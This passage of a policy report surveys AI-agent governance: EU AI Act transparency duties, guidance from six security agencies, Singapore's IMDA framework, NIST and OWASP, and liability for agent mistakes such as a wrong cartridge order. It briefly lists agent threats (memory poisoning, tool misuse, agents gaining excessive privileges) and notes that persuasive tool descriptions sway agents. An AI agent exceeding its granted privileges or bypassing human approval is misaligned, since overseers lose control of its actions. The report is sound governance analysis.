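Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain this duty. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider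 can't predict when the agent will deal with people, it must build in disclosure for every situation where that is reasonably likely.

In the cartridge errand, the agent's message to Mike would probably have to state that an AI agent sent it on the user's behalf. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines extend this duty to third parties the agent encounters, as well as the person who instructed it. The guidelines are non-binding but are meant to shape enforcement, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Breaching the underlying obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

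Disclosure would help Mike judge the message, but it wouldn't stop the agent from writing to the wrong Mike. The Act's stricter safety requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and they take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An agent that screens job applicants could fall into that class, but one that orders printer cartridges almost certainly wouldn't.

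### Voluntary guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, advises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses, but creates no legal duties. Each part is for particular readers. Advice on design, for example, is mainly for developers, while advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators.

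One recommendation is that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Chrome's fixed list of sensitive sites meets this standard, but Chrome meets it only partly for purchases because it relies on a model to recognise them. The agencies also give toolmakers some duties that the Forum leaves out. They want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

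The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many products already on sale do much riskier or more sensitive work. Even the cartridge agent reads private mail and spends money, although a business could bring it closer to the advice by giving it a separate mailbox for receipts and a card with a low limit.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that these organisations require human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, and that they audit whether those approvals are working. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance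 Framework For Agentic AI*.

To find gaps in responsibility between companies, IMDA advises an organisation to check that its contracts with suppliers divide up duties such as security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a duty has no owner, the organisation should reconsider whether it can accept the risk, and perhaps give the agent less access. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that a May update, version 1.5, kept the framework's structure and added guidance on the risks of several agents working together.

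In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which aims to produce voluntary guidelines for the companies and industry groups that write technical standards. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also plans security evaluations that would help consumers compare agents, which is close to what Anthropic requested. The initiative sets no requirements for products, but the law firm Pillsbury expects it could influence what large customers and regulators demand.

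OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking web security flaws, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list is a voluntary reference for people who build and secure agents. The six agencies recommend using OWASP's work for threat modelling, and IMDA refers organisations to a related OWASP document on threats to agents, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and agents gaining excessive privileges. A product builder could use such a list to name the party responsible for defending against each threat.

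These documents define "deployer" differently. The Forum uses it for the company that offers an agent to users, while the AI Act uses it for a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority. An office that subscribes to a cartridge-buying agent is therefore a user to the Forum but a deployer under the Act, and IMDA also treats it as a deploying organisation. If the office reads only the Forum's brief, it may conclude that audit logs are entirely the supplier's job.

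The Act excludes deployers acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity (European Commission, 2026), such as someone using an agent to order cartridges for a home printer. This makes sense because a household has no security team and can't negotiate its supplier's contract, but it leaves consumers heavily dependent on the product builder.

### Who pays for a mistake

None of this guidance settles who should pay when an agent buys or sends the wrong thing. The six agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but don't specify who should be responsible. Fines on providers under the AI Act don't refund the user.

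A company's terms can also impose a duty without creating a right to compensation. A developer who bypassed the human confirmation that Google's terms require would break their agreement with Google, but the user might still need a separate legal claim to recover any money lost. Google warns users that Chrome's agent may make unwanted purchases, but that warning alone doesn't determine who bears the loss.

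In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case is only a partial analogy for a shopping agent, which acts for the buyer, because Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the seller. The ruling supports holding a person or company responsible instead of the software, but it doesn't settle whether that should be the user or the agent's supplier.

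If the user had signed a $60 limit through AP2, the shop or card provider should have rejected the $212 cartridge order, and the signed record would help the user prove that. If the limit had been $300, the order would have passed every check even though the user wanted only four cartridges. Recovering the money would then depend on the shop's returns policy, the product's terms and local consumer law.

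A refund can't undo the harm if an agent sends a receipt to the wrong person. An agent may also harm someone who never chose to use one, such as a stranger who loses a place on a gym's waiting list because of what the agent did.

Proving the cause can be difficult too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment approved through a chain of agents, each with a narrow job. If the payment is wrong, scattered logs may not show which agent or design choice caused the error. A user is even less likely to find the cause, because the product builder and its suppliers hold most of the records.

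### Should the user be responsible?

There is a reasonable case for making users responsible, since they choose the agent, decide what it can access and benefit from its work. The user may be the only one who knows that "four cartridges" meant four single ones, and checking a clearly laid-out shopping basket takes a few seconds. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users are more skilled and willing to take risks than others. If developers had to pay for every mistake, they might remove features that careful users want, and some users would stop checking or falsely claim that the agent had misunderstood them.

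The case against holding users responsible is that they control very little of what goes wrong and often miss errors even when asked to check. IMDA expects over-trust to become a bigger problem as agents become more capable. The Forum warns that some approval steps may create only an illusion of oversight. It would be unfair for a company to advertise an agent that works while its user is away, then blame the user for not watching it.

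The product builder can also spread the cost of small mistakes. If one order in 10,000 went wrong and the average loss was $150, refunding every affected customer would cost an average of 1.5 cents per order. The builder would then have a financial reason to reduce errors and could see from its records which were most common. Refunds on this scale wouldn't cover the loss of a company database, so larger risks would need insurance, tighter limits on access, or an explicit agreement about who pays.

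Responsibility should depend on who could realistically have prevented the mistake. A user who approved an order after seeing "16 cartridges, $212, no returns" should usually bear the cost. If the screen showed only "4", the product builder should pay, but could seek reimbursement from the tool supplier if the supplier's connector reported the wrong quantity. If the agent exceeds a spending limit that the builder promised to enforce, the builder should still be responsible even if the user didn't notice.
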